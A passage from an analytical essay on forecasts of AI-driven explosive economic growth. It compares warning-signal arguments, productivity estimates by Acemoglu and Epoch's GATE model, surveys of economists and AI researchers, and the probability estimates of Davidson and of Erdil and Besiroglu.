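Nordhaus expected an approaching singularity to give clear warning signals, which would leave people time to prepare. The amount of time depends on σ. In his model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to the effective amount of capital per worker raised to the power ρ. For capital's share to rise from today's 47.3 percent to 80 percent, this ratio has to rise to about four and a half times its current level. The table shows how long that would take if effective capital per worker grew by 15 percent a year.

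| σ | ρ | Necessary increase in effective capital per worker | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 1,760-fold | 53 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20-fold | 21 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 4.5-fold | 11 |

Growth would speed up along the way, so the real times would be shorter. With σ at 1.25, as in the simulation, people would still have decades of warning. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, the warning might be a decade or less.

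AI could also change σ itself. The data show how well past machines replaced people, and a machine that could do a whole job unaided might have a very different σ from one that needs an operator. Trends in capital's share before such a machine existed would be a poor guide to what happened afterwards.

The warning could be shorter still if AI transforms research first. AI laboratories make up a small part of the economy, so their researchers could become far more productive without much effect on national output. The statistics would change only when new discoveries led to machines that produce goods and services. Trammell and Korinek describe the result as a nearly discontinuous change in economic conditions, with minimal warning in the usual indicators. They therefore argue that the absence of effects in today's data cannot rule out an imminent and dramatic change.

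This is logically correct, but it makes the theory hard to test, because data with no sign of acceleration are good evidence against a gradual acceleration but almost no evidence against an abrupt one. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to an acceleration within 20 years, and thinks there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no sign in today's data if no acceleration were coming. If an acceleration would normally build up gradually, with only a 30 percent chance of no sign at this stage, then seeing no sign should lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If it would come abruptly, with a 90 percent chance of no sign at this stage, the estimate should fall only to about 19 percent.

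Trammell and Korinek also expect automation to bring rapid growth at some point, whether or not economic data suggest that it is near. Because they give no date, their prediction cannot be proven wrong. In 2021, Davidson accepted that the lack of signs in macroeconomic data made explosive growth unlikely within the next 20 years, but he thought it hard to draw conclusions about later decades. He also suggested that the rapid growth of machine learning might itself be an early sign. That 20-year period ends in 2041, just before the median date of 2043 that he got from Roodman's model.

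Even an abrupt acceleration should produce some evidence before it shows up in total output. Laboratories would make faster progress with the same computing power and staff, companies would hand over entire tasks to AI instead of parts of them, and investors would order far more robots and factories. None of these changes would prove that explosive growth was coming. But if AI did nearly all AI research for years and none of them followed, those who predict an abrupt acceleration would have to explain why.

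### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to explosive growth within years, largely because forecasters make different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives one of the lowest estimates. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years, about 5 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent. The result is a rise in total factor productivity of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

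Acemoglu's estimate is small because AI affects few tasks and saves little on each. If it affected every task but still saved only 14 percent, productivity would rise by about 1.3 percent a year for a decade, which is substantial but far from explosive. His method suits a technology that makes some existing work cheaper. It is much less well suited to machines that replace people entirely, because it leaves out how higher output leads to more machines and research, which raise output further. His estimate is therefore a forecast that AI will remain limited for ten years, and it does not show what would happen if AI became more capable than that.

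Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) makes almost the opposite assumption, that enough computing power and good enough software can eventually automate every task. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Trammell and Korinek place GATE among models in which AI could automate nearly all research within several years, with rapid economic growth soon after, though they describe parts of these models as speculative. The weakest part is the link between computing power and the share of tasks that AI can do, since nobody has observed it near full automation. Jones and Tonetti instead extrapolate from past automation, and their results range from a barely visible change in growth to a growth rate above 10 percent, depending on how fast machines improve.

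The simulation by Davidson and colleagues also starts after the hardest assumption has come true, with machines already doing all software research. In the simulation, growth explodes within six years, counted from that point rather than from today.

Forecasts of when AI could reach that level also vary with the method. Trammell and Korinek cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI would progress from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month, or about 170 hours, in a little over four years. They also compare how much data AI and people need to learn a skill. Current AI needs perhaps 10,000 times as much, but the amount has roughly halved each year. On that trend, AI would learn as efficiently as people after about 13 years, though the gap is so uncertain that Trammell and Korinek allow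 one to two decades. In 2025, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for AI that could do any intellectual task a person can was 2033, which falls between the dates implied by the two trends.

Economists who forecast growth directly have been much more cautious. In 2021 Davidson described the most recent and comprehensive survey he could find of economists' growth forecasts to 2100. On average, the economists expected income per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year, and all of them saw at least a 90 percent chance that average growth would stay below 5 percent. Their answers suggested that they gave explosive growth a probability far below 1 percent.

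The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The economists saw twentieth-century growth figures but nothing about earlier accelerations or about AI, and nobody asked them about outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. A low average growth rate is also compatible with explosive growth late in the period. If growth were 2 percent for 71 years and then 30 percent for nine, it would average only 4.8 percent over the 80 years.

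AI researchers gave very different answers in a 2017 survey that asked about automation instead of growth. They put the chance of AI that would enable full automation by 2080 at about 30 or about 60 percent, depending on how the question was worded. A difference that large from wording alone suggests many had no firm view. The two surveys do not directly contradict each other, since an economist could expect full automation and still think bottlenecks would keep growth low.

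### The authors' own odds

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI would then lead to explosive growth. All three figures are minimums, and his best estimates may be higher.

For the first probability, he could draw on several forecasts besides the survey of AI researchers. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated about a 70 percent chance of human-level AI by 2080, based on the computing power needed to match the brain. His own earlier study, which compared AI with other technological projects, put the chance at about 15 percent. The second probability reflects the objections to explosive growth, especially bottlenecks such as tasks that are hard to automate.

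Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic. They give roughly even odds that, before 2100, AI will both automate work widely and growth will then become explosive. They warn against high confidence in this estimate, because several counterarguments are credible and the growth models are untested in such conditions. They also give similar odds of explosive growth on the assumption that AI can already do nearly all work. The two estimates are consistent only if they think such AI is very likely this century. For example, if the chance of such AI is 85 percent and the chance that it then causes explosive growth is 60 percent, the combined probability is 51 percent.

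They also report Davidson's conditional probability as 30 percent, while his own text gives more than one third. By his figure, even if advanced AI were certain to arrive in time, his minimum probability would rise only from 10 percent to one third. They and Davidson may therefore disagree about what AI would do to growth as well as about whether it will arrive.

AI has advanced a great deal since this work was published, which mainly affects the first of Davidson's two probabilities. If the first were now 90 percent and the second were still one third, the probability of explosive growth this century would be 30 percent. But the Metaculus forecast of 2033 covers only intellectual tasks, while Davidson's scenario also requires robots that can do physical work, where progress has been slower.

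New evidence on the second probability is mixed. Davidson and colleagues have since shown that software, chips and the wider economy can reinforce one another enough for growth to explode before machines do everything. Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, which makes the remaining human work a bigger obstacle. So far, improvements in AI have provided more evidence that machines can take over research and office work than evidence of how quickly the rest of the economy would respond.
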